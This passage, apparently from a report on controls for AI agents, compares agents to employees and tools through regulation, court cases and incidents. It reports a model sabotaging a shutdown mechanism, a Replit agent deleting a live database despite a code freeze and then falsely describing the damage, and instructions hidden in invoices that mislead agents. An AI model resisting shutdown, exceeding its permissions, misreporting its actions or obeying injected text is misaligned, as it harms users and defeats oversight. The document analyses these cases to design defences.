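In *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, the law firm Snell & Wilmer worries that an automated system may perform steps that a registered person would have had to "supervise, document, or validate". Suppose a broker-dealer's AI surveillance agent closes an alert about a suspicious trade. If the broker-dealer's procedures require a qualified person to review such alerts, it has missed a required review, even if the agent was right. A compliance officer can look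 for such gaps by checking whether a rule assigns any of the agent's tasks to a person.

Under all of these readings, the firm remains responsible. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) stresses that brokerages are still responsible for compliance when they use generative AI. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes the same view of AI agents and reminded firms in November that regulatory duties stay with the business and its senior managers.

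### What a supervising lawyer has to do

Lawyers have a rule that seems to fit the employee frame better. Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules of professional conduct covers nonlawyers who help a lawyer, such as paralegals and investigators. Most US states have adopted the model rules in some form.

The American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) has three parts. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's professional obligations. A lawyer who directly supervises the nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with those obligations. Finally, a lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if the lawyer ordered or knowingly approved it, or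 if the lawyer, as a manager or direct supervisor, learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to take reasonable action.

Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent to sort a client's documents and send the relevant ones to the other side. If the firm applied Rule 5.3 by analogy, its partners would decide which documents the agent may handle and who reviews its choices. The lawyer on the case would check a sample, along with everything the agent had marked as possibly confidential. If she learned a day later that the agent had sent out a privileged memo, she would have to try to get it back.

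But calling the agent an assistant could make the lawyer's position easier to defend. *Watching Over, Watching Out* (2012), an article in the Kansas Law Review, explains that Rule 5.3 does not impose vicarious liability, meaning automatic responsibility for another person's conduct. A lawyer who supervised a paralegal properly and knew nothing of the misconduct has a defense under the rule. If the agent is only a tool, that defense does not apply, because no other person was involved. A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case is then answerable under her own duties of competence and honesty to the court. Law firms should therefore use Rule 5.3 to add supervision without letting it replace those duties.

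In 2012, the ABA changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance". Criminal Defense Wiki's *American Bar Association Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2010) has the earlier version, with "Assistant" in the title. The new word covers more than people working in the firm, but the history gives little support to the view, held by some writers on legal technology, that the change opened the rule to machines.

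The 2012 changes were about outsourcing. According to ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*, they revised the commentary but not the text of the rules. The new comments use "outsourcing" more broadly than its usual sense of sending work overseas, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2013). Under the rule's commentary, outside help includes a document management company and an internet service that stores client information. That brings the rule closer to technology, but the lawyer is still dealing with a provider that employs people and signs contracts. The body of the rule still refers to a "person's conduct", as in Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*.

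The ABA addressed generative AI directly in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, managing lawyers should set clear policies on the use of these tools, and supervising lawyers should make sure the firm's lawyers and other staff are trained and follow their professional obligations when using them. For vendors' tools, the opinion draws on earlier outsourcing advice, such as checking a vendor's credentials and security policies and agreeing on confidentiality. How closely a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task.

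These duties cover supervising the people who use the AI and dealing carefully with the company that supplies it. Attorney AI Tools' *ABA Formal Opinion 512 Explained* goes further, saying that the opinion treats the tools themselves as "nonlawyer assistance" under Rule 5.3. The difference matters most for agents. A policy about staff using a chatbot relies on somebody reading the answer before acting on it. When an agent sends documents by itself, nobody reads them first unless the firm adds a review step, and the idea of supervising an assistant is a useful reminder to add one.

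### Staff controls that work without a mind

Companies have long given clerks individual logins, restricted their access and removed it when they leave. They have also done much of this for ordinary programs, so these controls suit software whether or not it resembles a clerk. FINRA lists limited access for "human and non-human accounts" under technology management.

The most detailed official discussion of such controls for agents comes from the US standards agency NIST. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft creates no duties and presents many of the important points as questions. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity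 center, the NCCoE, now takes comments on a rolling basis (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

The first control is a separate identity. If the invoice agent runs under its manager's login, it can release payments because the manager can, and the records will list its actions as hers. Almazora reports that criminals use brokers' stolen credentials on clearing-firm platforms, where a single login gives access to every account the broker handles. An agent with a borrowed login can likewise access everything the login's owner can. Giving the agent its own account works because computers grant, refuse and record access by account, whether a person or an agent is using it.

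Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. This is hard to settle in general because people disagree about how to count agents, but a firm can still give each of its deployments a separate account.

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its job requires. Software often carries a token, a digital pass that lists what the holder may do and for how long. If an AI agent that processes invoices tries to change a supplier's bank details, the payment system checks its token and blocks the change because the token doesn't permit it. The change is blocked whether the agent misread its instructions, followed text that a fraudster had hidden in an invoice, or had some goal of its own.

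Deciding what the job requires is difficult. A clerk's tasks are fairly predictable, but Booth and colleagues point out that a company may not be able to fully predict which actions an agent will need to take when it deploys the agent. It is better to start with access to invoices and purchase orders and have the agent request anything else, which its owner can grant for that one task, than to grant broad access so that the agent never gets stuck, as companies may be tempted to do. Firms also have to consider combinations of permissions, since an agent allowed to read both salary bands and staff schedules could work out what a particular person earns.

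The owner is the person the firm has named as responsible for the agent. This control depends on the owner's human nature, since the owner can worry about losing a job and can be asked to explain a decision. Booth and colleagues propose linking an agent's identity to specific users so that companies can maintain accountability for what it does. The firm has to keep that link up to date. If the owner moves to another department and nobody takes over, the agent keeps processing invoices under the name of someone who is no longer responsible for it.

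Activity logs work best when they come from the systems the agent uses. The payment system can record that the agent's account opened invoice 4471 at 10:02 and queued it at 10:03, and that record is reliable even if the agent's memo is wrong. The agent should not be able to edit this record. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a way that others can verify. Actions are much easier to verify, because an agent's account of its own intent is weak evidence, like its claim to have checked the amounts.

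Firms can easily remove an employee's access because resignation or dismissal starts a process in the personnel department. Nothing similar happens when a team stops using an AI agent, and its account may stay open for years. Making access expire after 90 days unless the owner renews it solves most of this problem. When a firm shuts an agent down, it also has to cancel stored passwords, scheduled jobs and any access the agent passed on to other agents. Removing these permissions works whether or not the agent would have followed an instruction to stop. FINRA tells brokerages to revoke vendors' access when the relationship ends, which is a useful model for agents that a vendor supplies.

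Segregation of duties, which prevents anyone from completing a transaction alone, only partly works for software. Separate permissions can keep one account from both preparing and releasing a payment. But companies also use segregation to get a second, independent judgment, and separate accounts don't provide that.

### Controls that need a person

If a firm applies its staff procedures to AI agents, some of those controls will do very little, but the firm may still count them as protection.

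Sanctions work on people because they change their behavior to avoid losing money or standing, and their colleagues notice. Writing "you will be fined for errors" into an AI agent's instructions may change its output, but only in the way that any other wording might, because the agent has no salary to lose. Some legal scholars want to give AI systems assets so that fines could deter them, as described earlier, but no accounts department can rely on that today, so penalties have to fall on the firm, its managers or the vendor. A firm can write the vendor's share into the contract, for example by making the vendor pay for errors that follow an update it didn't announce. The closest replacement for penalizing the agent itself is an automatic limit. If spot checks find more than a set number of errors in a week, the agent can't queue payments until somebody has found the cause.

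Switching off a faulty agent stops it from doing more damage, just as dismissing a dishonest clerk does. But fear of dismissal is also supposed to prevent the first offense, and there is little reason to expect an agent to have that fear in a useful form. The experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism suggests that a threat could even backfire. Unlike dismissing a clerk, removing one agent may also leave the same model making the same mistake in other departments, so the firm needs an inventory of where else the model runs.

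References are useful because people take their habits with them when they change jobs. Under FINRA's supervision rule, a brokerage must investigate the character, reputation, qualifications and experience of anyone it applies to register. If the person has been registered before, the brokerage must also review their most recent Form U5, which their previous firm filed when they left, or show that it made reasonable efforts to do so.

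A satisfied customer's recommendation of an AI agent is much weaker evidence than a former employer's reference for a job candidate. The other company may have used an earlier model, with different instructions and access to different records. A firm can instead test the agent on its own documents, using the exact version it plans to deploy. FastTrackr also gives advice that is good for software but would make no sense for an employee: contracts should require notice of material changes and testing before they take effect, with a right to go back to the old version.

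A training certificate is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for an employee. An employee who passes a course on money laundering will probably remember the main points next month and can apply them to cases the course didn't include. A model may pass the same exam because similar questions were in its training data, then fail to apply the rule halfway through a long task. The vendor may also replace the model the night after the exam. The firm should retest after any such change, using a fixed set of realistic cases and some new ones so that nobody can tune the system to the old ones. The certificate should name the version it covers and lapse when that version changes.

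Professional conscience is harder to replace. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts has values her manager can't edit, a professional body behind her and a license to protect. An agent may also refuse a dishonest instruction if its developer trained it to. But the manager can reword the request, and may be able to change the agent's instructions or switch to a more compliant model, without leaving a witness who might report it. The firm can put a block in the payment software and send the agent's warnings to someone outside the manager's control. It should also keep a person with professional duties at the points where judgment matters most. None of these measures fully replaces an accountant who notices something that no one thought to prohibit.

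Scale weakens these controls because most work slowly. A clerk who handles 50 invoices a day and gets one in 200 wrong makes a mistake about every four days. An agent with the same error rate that handles 20,000 invoices a day makes 100 mistakes a day, and they may all be the same mistake. By a monthly performance review, it will have made about 3,000. Hourly limits on the number and value of transactions are more useful here than the rules in a staff handbook.

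### Two agents, one model and one payment

Suppose a company has two AI agents in its accounts department. The first reads each invoice, calculates the amount due and prepares the payment. The second reviews the payment and releases it. They have different names, accounts and permissions, and they look like two clerks on the organization chart, but both run on the same model.

The arrangement would pass a check designed for people. FINRA's supervision rule prohibits supervisors from supervising their own activities or anyone on whom their pay or job depends. The second agent has its own account and no pay, so it would formally comply with both prohibitions.

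The separate permissions give protection. A fraudster who steals the first agent's credentials can prepare a false payment but can't release it. If the first agent malfunctions and prepares the same payment 50 times, no money leaves the bank until the second agent releases it.

The second judgment is worth much less. Suppose the first agent overpays on 2% of invoices because it misreads discounts. In 10,000 invoices, that makes 200 wrong payments. In separate tests, the second agent also misreads 2% of invoices. If its errors were independent of the first agent's, it would miss 2% of those 200 overpayments, or four. But two copies of one model are likely to misread the same discount lines. The table shows how much this matters, using assumed figures for the agents and the tool group's miss rate in the ALEX-3 experiment for the manager.

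| Who approves the payment | Share of the first agent's errors missed | Wrong payments per 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| An agent whose errors are unrelated | 2% | 4 |
| A manager as thorough as those in the experiment | 59% | 118 |
| An agent on the same model that shares most errors | 80% | 160 |
| An agent on the same model that shares every error | 100% | 200 |

An auditor who tested the agents separately and multiplied their error rates would expect four wrong payments. If the agents shared 80% of their errors, the true number would be 40 times that. To measure the overlap, the auditor should collect invoices that the first agent got wrong and see how many the second agent catches. Testing the second agent on randomly chosen errors would make it look better than it is, because many of those would be errors that neither agent tends to make.

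Judging by the manager's row, the obvious remedy of replacing the second agent with a person might help only slightly if that person is hurried and reads the same documents, though checking one amount on one invoice is easier than reviewing a whole budget.

Fraud is a bigger problem than misreading. When one clerk prepares payments and another approves them, a dishonest clerk has to persuade the other to join in, and risks being reported. If AI agents do both jobs, a single administrator who can edit both sets of instructions can tell the first agent to prepare a fraudulent payment and the second to approve it. An outsider may be able to do the same by hiding instructions in an invoice that both agents read, since text that fools one copy of a model will often fool another.

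In a safer design, different people should control the two agents' instructions and permissions, and neither person should be able to change both. The second agent should not be able to edit the amount or the bank details. It should also work from the original invoice and purchase order, because the first agent's memo could pass on a mistake or a hidden instruction.

The company should then add a check that doesn't use a language model. An ordinary program can take the agreed discount from the contract database, recalculate the amount and block any payment that differs by more than a few cents. The program doesn't read invoices, so a redesigned invoice won't cause an error, though a wrong discount in the database will. Running the second agent on a different developer's model may also help, but the company should measure how much, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

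Payments to a supplier whose bank details have changed still need a person. An employee should call the supplier on a number the company already had, because a fraudulent invoice can list the fraudster's own number. A brokerage that follows FINRA's latest suggestions would go further and keep both agents out of the payment system, so the second agent could recommend a payment but not release it.

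## Court cases and incidents in which the comparison mattered

Firms often learn only after something has gone wrong whether a judge, a customer or their own staff will accept their description of AI. This section describes three court cases and two workplace episodes in which people relied on such a description, and two kinds of state law that try to stop people from using one as an excuse.

These examples can't show how often a comparison misleads people. If a comparison leads a firm to adopt a good control, the firm has no accident to report, and many disputes settle before a judge writes anything. Suppose 10,000 firms call their AI agents tools and 50 of them lose data, while 1,000 firms call theirs employees and 5 lose data. Someone following the news would see ten times as many accidents among the firms that say "tool", although the risk is 0.5% in both groups. Nobody has either count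 for real firms. A single case can still show who made a comparison and how it led to a decision.

### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after their grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada employees later told Moffatt the airline did not allow this. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares, and the airline replied that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure.

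The claim went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada also argued there that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*).

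The tribunal read Air Canada's argument as "in effect" a claim that its chatbot was a legal person. People who retell the case tend to drop those two words and report that the airline made the claim itself. In the tribunal's summary, the airline had put the chatbot in the same category as its staff, but this comparison would not have helped its defense. A company is generally liable for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work, so Moffatt would have had much the same claim if a call center worker had given the same advice. The airline's argument works only if the chatbot is independent of the airline in a way that no employee is.

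The tribunal reasoned instead that a chatbot, though interactive, "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for the whole site. This made the case an ordinary claim of negligent misrepresentation, in which a customer reasonably relies on a careless false statement and loses money. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also held that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

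The website comparison settles who pays, but it helps less in deciding what the airline should check. Someone can proofread a static page once, while a chatbot that composes its answers would need repeated tests on each fare rule. It is unclear whether Air Canada needed to run such tests, because it gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and in November 2022 many company chatbots still chose from replies that people had written in advance.

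Other courts don't have to follow the decision. The employee who argued Air Canada's case may not have been a lawyer. An $880 dispute doesn't show that the airline's management thought of the chatbot as an independent being, or that anyone there had thought about the question before Moffatt complained.

### The inventor with no legal identity

Stephen Thaler applied for an Australian patent on a food container and some devices for attracting attention. He named DABUS ("device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience"), an AI system he owned, as the inventor. The patent office refused the application because DABUS is not a human being. In July 2021, a single judge of the Federal Court of Australia overturned the refusal in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*.

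The judge spent several pages on neurons and the artificial networks loosely modeled on them. He explained that systems before DABUS paired two kinds of network. Random disturbances made one produce a stream of possible ideas, and the other picked out those that seemed new or useful. The pair supposedly imitated a circuit in the human brain, in which the cerebral cortex generates the stream and the thalamus directs attention to the interesting parts. The judge accepted that DABUS mimicked aspects of human brain function "in one sense".

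The judge did not want to anthropomorphize the algorithms. He declined to comment on Thaler's claim that DABUS perceives and thinks like a person, and considered it only semi-autonomous. His three formal reasons for allowing an AI inventor had little to do with brains. First, "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and can refer to a person or a thing. Second, for some inventions it would be unrealistic to call any human the inventor. Third, nothing in the Patents Act ruled out an AI inventor, and the Act's stated object was to promote innovation.

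The first reason would hold even for a machine that worked nothing like a brain, such as a dishwasher. The brain comparison may still have made a refusal seem out of touch. The judge asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?" But the judgment records the reasons he gave, and we can't tell from it how much the comparison influenced him.

He had compared DABUS to a brain on the question of who invented the container. But DABUS could not own a patent, so he also had to explain how the invention could belong to Thaler. For this he compared DABUS to an animal, whose offspring belong to its owner.

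Five judges unanimously reversed the decision in April 2022, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). They started from section 15 of the Act, under which only four kinds of person may receive a patent:

- the inventor
- someone who would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them
- someone who derives title from either of these
- the legal representative of any of these who has died

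The first judge had treated these as separate routes, so Thaler could use the second or third even though DABUS did not qualify under the first. The appeal judges read the list as a chain that begins with a human inventor. Something without a legal identity cannot make an assignment. The judges found support in the history of patents, which since 1624 had rewarded human ingenuity.

That history also shows how much a word's legal meaning can differ from its everyday one. English law once counted a person who brought an invention home from abroad as its "true and first inventor", because travel was dangerous and importing the invention seemed as deserving as devising it. A machine's ability to come up with something new, as an inventor does in the everyday sense, is therefore a poor guide to whether it is an inventor under a statute.

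The appeal judges noted that almost none of the technical background in the first judge's ruling was in evidence. Thaler's side replied that this material was uncontroversial and was not part of the legal basis for the ruling. The judges wrote that the debate about AI was worthwhile but had "clouded" a prosaic question about the wording of the Act. They did not decide whether DABUS resembles a brain, and did not need to, because even a perfect copy of a brain would have had no legal identity and could not have assigned a patent. The High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal.

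Thaler might have had a better chance if he had called DABUS a tool. Both sides agreed that he was not the inventor, but the appeal judges pointed out that inventorship is a question of law, and they left open whether the invention had a human inventor. To decide that, they would have considered that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code and paid the running costs. He might still have lost, because an inventor has to contribute materially to the inventive concept, and paying for a computer does not obviously do that.

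The practical lesson for company lawyers is to record each person's contributions during a project. Thinking of the AI as a tool gives a team an obvious reason to keep these records. If the team thinks of the AI as the inventor instead, it may not see the need until a patent office asks it to name a human inventor.

### Workday and two meanings of "agent"

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that process applications through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday instead of the companies, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

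Workday answered that it sells software and that the discrimination laws don't cover software vendors. But these laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that an outside company can be an agent if an employer has handed over to it something employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company uses people or software to do it. Lin relied partly on an older case about a company that ran a retirement plan and used mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The court in that case had considered only which job the employer had delegated to the company, not how it calculated the payments.

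The agent in Lin's ruling is the company Workday, not an AI agent. But the order also mentions delegating work to "an automated agent" and compares "software decisionmakers" with human ones, so someone who read only those sentences might think the court had recognized a computer program as a legal agent.

Something can fit either meaning without fitting the other. The first three rows of the table follow examples in the order, and the last extends the order's remark that delivering a rejection does not make an email provider an agent.

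| Example | AI agent in the technical sense? | Is the outside company an agent of the employer? |
|---|---|---|
| A company calculates pensions from mortality tables | No | Yes |
| Screening software recommends some applicants and rejects others | Not necessarily | Yes, if employers have delegated the screening |
| An employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out people over 40 | No | No |
| An AI system writes to applicants whom a recruiter has already rejected | Yes | Probably not |

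If Workday's product were like the spreadsheet, the federal claims would have failed. Comparing Workday to an employee would also have helped it. The federal appeals court for the region had held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of these laws, partly because the employer is already liable and has a strong reason to correct them. Lin distinguished Workday from those supervisors because it is not an individual with limited resources and nobody had alleged that its customers tightly control its tools. She also rejected a comparison to an employment agency, because Mobley had found the job openings himself and did not allege facts showing that Workday recruits candidates.

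Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Its customers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. That gap is the best argument for treating such a vendor as an agent. The gap depends on what vendors and employers can know and control, and it would be just as serious if the vendor used prejudiced clerks instead of software.

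At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the tools have a disproportionate effect on protected groups.

In May 2025 she let people over 40 begin joining the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought evidence common to all of them could be used to examine the central issue, whether the system disadvantages older applicants. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from the state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal in the middle of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

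More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify much larger classes, which it said could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company still calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. Workday argues that its customers turn on and configure the features, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

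The dispute is now largely about records. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people. It also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications to most employers end that way. The relevant comparison is between how often this happens to older applicants and to younger ones. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyze that because the data it had handed over do not contain ages.

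Lin also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs can't see it. An employer that relies on a vendor's tests may also be unable to see the data behind them. It should keep its own record of which features were on, what they recommended for each applicant and who made the decision, and run its own comparison of outcomes by group. Those records are useful whether a court treats the vendor as an agent or a toolmaker.

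### Laws against two excuses

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law, Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, prohibits the argument that the tribunal thought Air Canada was making.

The California bill blocks the mistaken inference that a defendant is not responsible for harm because an AI system acted on its own. An analysis for the California Legislature gave the examples of a defendant who makes this claim after an AI system misdiagnoses a patient or writes something defamatory. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, also had chatbots in mind. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm.

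The law firm Baker Botts traces the idea to IBM, which said in 1979 that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. California agrees with the premise but still lets firms use computers to make decisions, as long as the firms don't shift responsibility for the results to the computer.

The ban is narrow, as Baker Botts says, and does not make anyone automatically liable. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, and an injured person usually still has to prove that lack of care. The defendant can also argue that it did not cause or could not have foreseen the harm.

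Firms could revive the old excuse by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly tells several companies that one of their suppliers is a fraud, and the supplier sues. The firm can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have expected an agent that matches invoices to make accusations. Both arguments rest on much the same fact, but with the second, the firm would face questions about its own conduct, such as whether it tested the agent's messages and why the agent could write to outsiders at all. The argument will be hard to sustain if the firm didn't test the messages and had no good reason to give the agent that access.

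Idaho passed a law in 2022 that bars granting personhood to AI, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. Idaho's law also covers animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's also covers bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. The legislators were evidently at least as concerned about legal rights for nature as about AI.

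These laws prevent courts from treating an AI as a person on the grounds that it behaves like one. In those states, they rule out the theories of AI personhood that some scholars defend, but they do not settle who pays for the damage. In Utah, a firm could agree that its AI agent is not a person and still argue that the firm itself did nothing wrong. California's law removes an excuse but does not decide what AI is.

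Neither kind of law would have changed much in Mobley's case, because Workday claims that its customers made the decisions, not that its software acted autonomously or is a person. AB 316 lets defendants blame another person or company, and that is likely to be a far more common defense than blaming the machine when several firms have built, configured and used the same system.

### Employee records for digital workers

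On July 9, 2024, Lattice, which sells human resources software, announced that it would give AI "digital workers" official employee records. Its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, wrote that the company would onboard and train them and give them goals, performance measures, a manager and access to suitable systems, as it would for any person.

Many people in human resources and technology objected. One critic, who worked at an AI company, wrote that treating AI agents as employees disrespected the humanity of real employees and implied that people were resources to measure against machines. Three days after the announcement, Lattice said it would not pursue digital workers in its product.

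Nothing had malfunctioned, and the critics mostly weren't complaining about the controls. Three items on Franklin's list would have been useful: the record of each agent, the limits on its access and the named manager. "Onboarding" could have meant testing. The goals and performance measures would have helped only if somebody acted on the scores.

If Lattice had announced a register of software agents with an owner and a list of permissions for each, it would probably have met little opposition or interest. In February 2025 Workday, the defendant in Mobley's case, announced a similar product, the "Agent System of Record", which lets companies register AI agents, define their roles and control their access. It borrows a good deal from personnel software but does not group the agents with employees.

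Lattice dropped the plan before any customer could try it, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the employee comparison leads to bad supervision. The people who objected were reacting to what the comparison implied about them. That reaction matters to a compliance officer who wants staff to report an agent's mistakes, because people who feel the company is measuring them against the agent may report too much or too little, or stop cooperating with it.

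### "I panicked"

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was trying out an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent wrote and ran code based on his plain-language instructions. About nine days in, after he had told it to change nothing without his permission, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

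Lemkin asked the agent what had happened. It replied that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, violated his explicit instructions, and destroyed months of work. It also said that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

That explanation sounds like the confession of a frightened junior employee, and many news reports repeated it as one. But the project was less than two weeks old, so there were no months of work to destroy, and the claim about restoring the data was also wrong. The agent correctly said that it had deleted the database, but Lemkin could check that himself. "I panicked" is no better as evidence than the invoice agent's claim to have checked the amounts, and it doesn't identify anything an investigator could fix.

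Lemkin complained that the agent had lied to him, but also that Replit offered no way to enforce a code freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

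| Explanation | What it suggests doing | Would it have saved the live data? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent panicked | Give it calmer or firmer instructions | Unreliable, since it already had firm ones |
| The agent disobeyed and lied | Stop trusting it, or replace it | Only if the next agent never makes the same mistake |
| The freeze was only an instruction | Block changes while a freeze is on | Yes |
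| The agent could reach the live database | Give it a separate copy to work on | Yes |

Lemkin declared the freeze in a conversation with the agent, but the agent still had access to the live database. The missing control was an account without permission to delete live data, which would have protected the records whatever the agent's reason for trying to delete them.

Thinking of the agent as an employee makes the instruction seem adequate, because a human contractor told to "change nothing" will usually comply, and one who doesn't can expect to be dismissed. But we can't fairly conclude that this comparison caused the loss. By Lemkin's account, the platform gave him no technical way to enforce the freeze, so he might have relied on an instruction even if he had thought of the agent as a tool. Most of the public information also comes from his own posts and Masad's replies, not from an independent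 investigation.

The false statement that the data couldn't be restored could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have started over. Someone should practice restoring the data without the agent before an accident happens, and the instructions should be stored where the agent can't edit them.

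## Tests of the personality and child-rearing comparisons

AI developers sometimes write about their models as characters whose values they have shaped. Anthropic, for example, publishes Claude's Constitution, which describes the values and temperament it wants its Claude models to have. When a vendor advertises that an agent runs on an honest and careful model, an auditor needs to know whether that predicts anything about how the agent will handle invoices.

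Researchers can test the personality and child-rearing comparisons. If a model has a personality, a trait it shows in one setting should predict what it does in others. If training a model is like raising a child, correcting a bad habit should make the habit rarer.

There is very little evidence that compliance staff or regulators use either comparison. Comparisons to children made up only 4% of the public's metaphors for AI, and the laws on companion chatbots regulate the chatbots' human-like manner but don't rely on it to predict their conduct. The closest example is in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It refers to auditing models for "concerning propensities" before release. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way, so it resembles a personality trait, but an engineer could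 also use the word for a valve that tends to stick. Auditors and compliance officers will probably see both comparisons mainly in what developers publish.

### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). A typical questionnaire asks people to rate how well short statements describe them, from 1 to 5. Someone might give a 5 to "does a thorough job", a 4 to "is a reliable worker" and a 2 to "can be somewhat careless". Carelessness indicates low conscientiousness, so that rating is reversed and the 2 counts as a 4. The conscientiousness score is the average of 5, 4 and 4, or about 4.3.

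To test a language model, researchers put a statement and the rating scale into the prompt and record the model's numerical answer. They repeat this with different wordings and settings, because the same model can give different answers.

The score is meaningful only if the test is reliable and valid. A test is reliable if statements about the same trait get similar ratings, and valid if its scores also relate to other measures as expected (high agreeableness should go with low aggression, for example). *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by Greg Serapio-García and colleagues, checked both in 18 models from the GPT, PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families. The researchers gave each model two personality questionnaires from different traditions and 11 tests of related characteristics. With some prompts, the larger models trained to follow instructions gave reliable and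 valid answers. The researchers could also raise or lower a trait by describing a character in the prompt, and the change carried over into social media posts the model wrote.

This shows that a model can describe a character consistently. But a good actor could produce both a rating and a social media post in character. An auditor can't tell from the questionnaire whether a model that rates itself 5 for thoroughness will check the discount line.

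### Self-ratings and conduct

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' self-ratings with their conduct. They first tested six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After this training, the models rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers on the five traits varied about 40% less from run to run.

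The researchers then gave 12 assistant models tasks that psychologists use on people. In one, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Another tested sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposite opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. To test honesty, they asked factual questions, half of them altered to include invented names or things, and compared the model's stated confidence with its accuracy. They also measured bias between social groups.

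Psychologists have a fair idea of which traits go with which behavior in people. Extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a self-rated trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Describing a character in the prompt widened the gap. Instructions to be agreeable greatly raised the models' self-rated agreeableness (by 3.95 on the researchers' statistical scale) but had almost no effect on their sycophancy (0.03, which could easily be chance). If the invoice agent is similar, opening its instructions with "you are a meticulous and skeptical accountant" will affect the tone of its memos more than how well it checks invoices. A firm can test this by running the same 200 invoices with and without that sentence.

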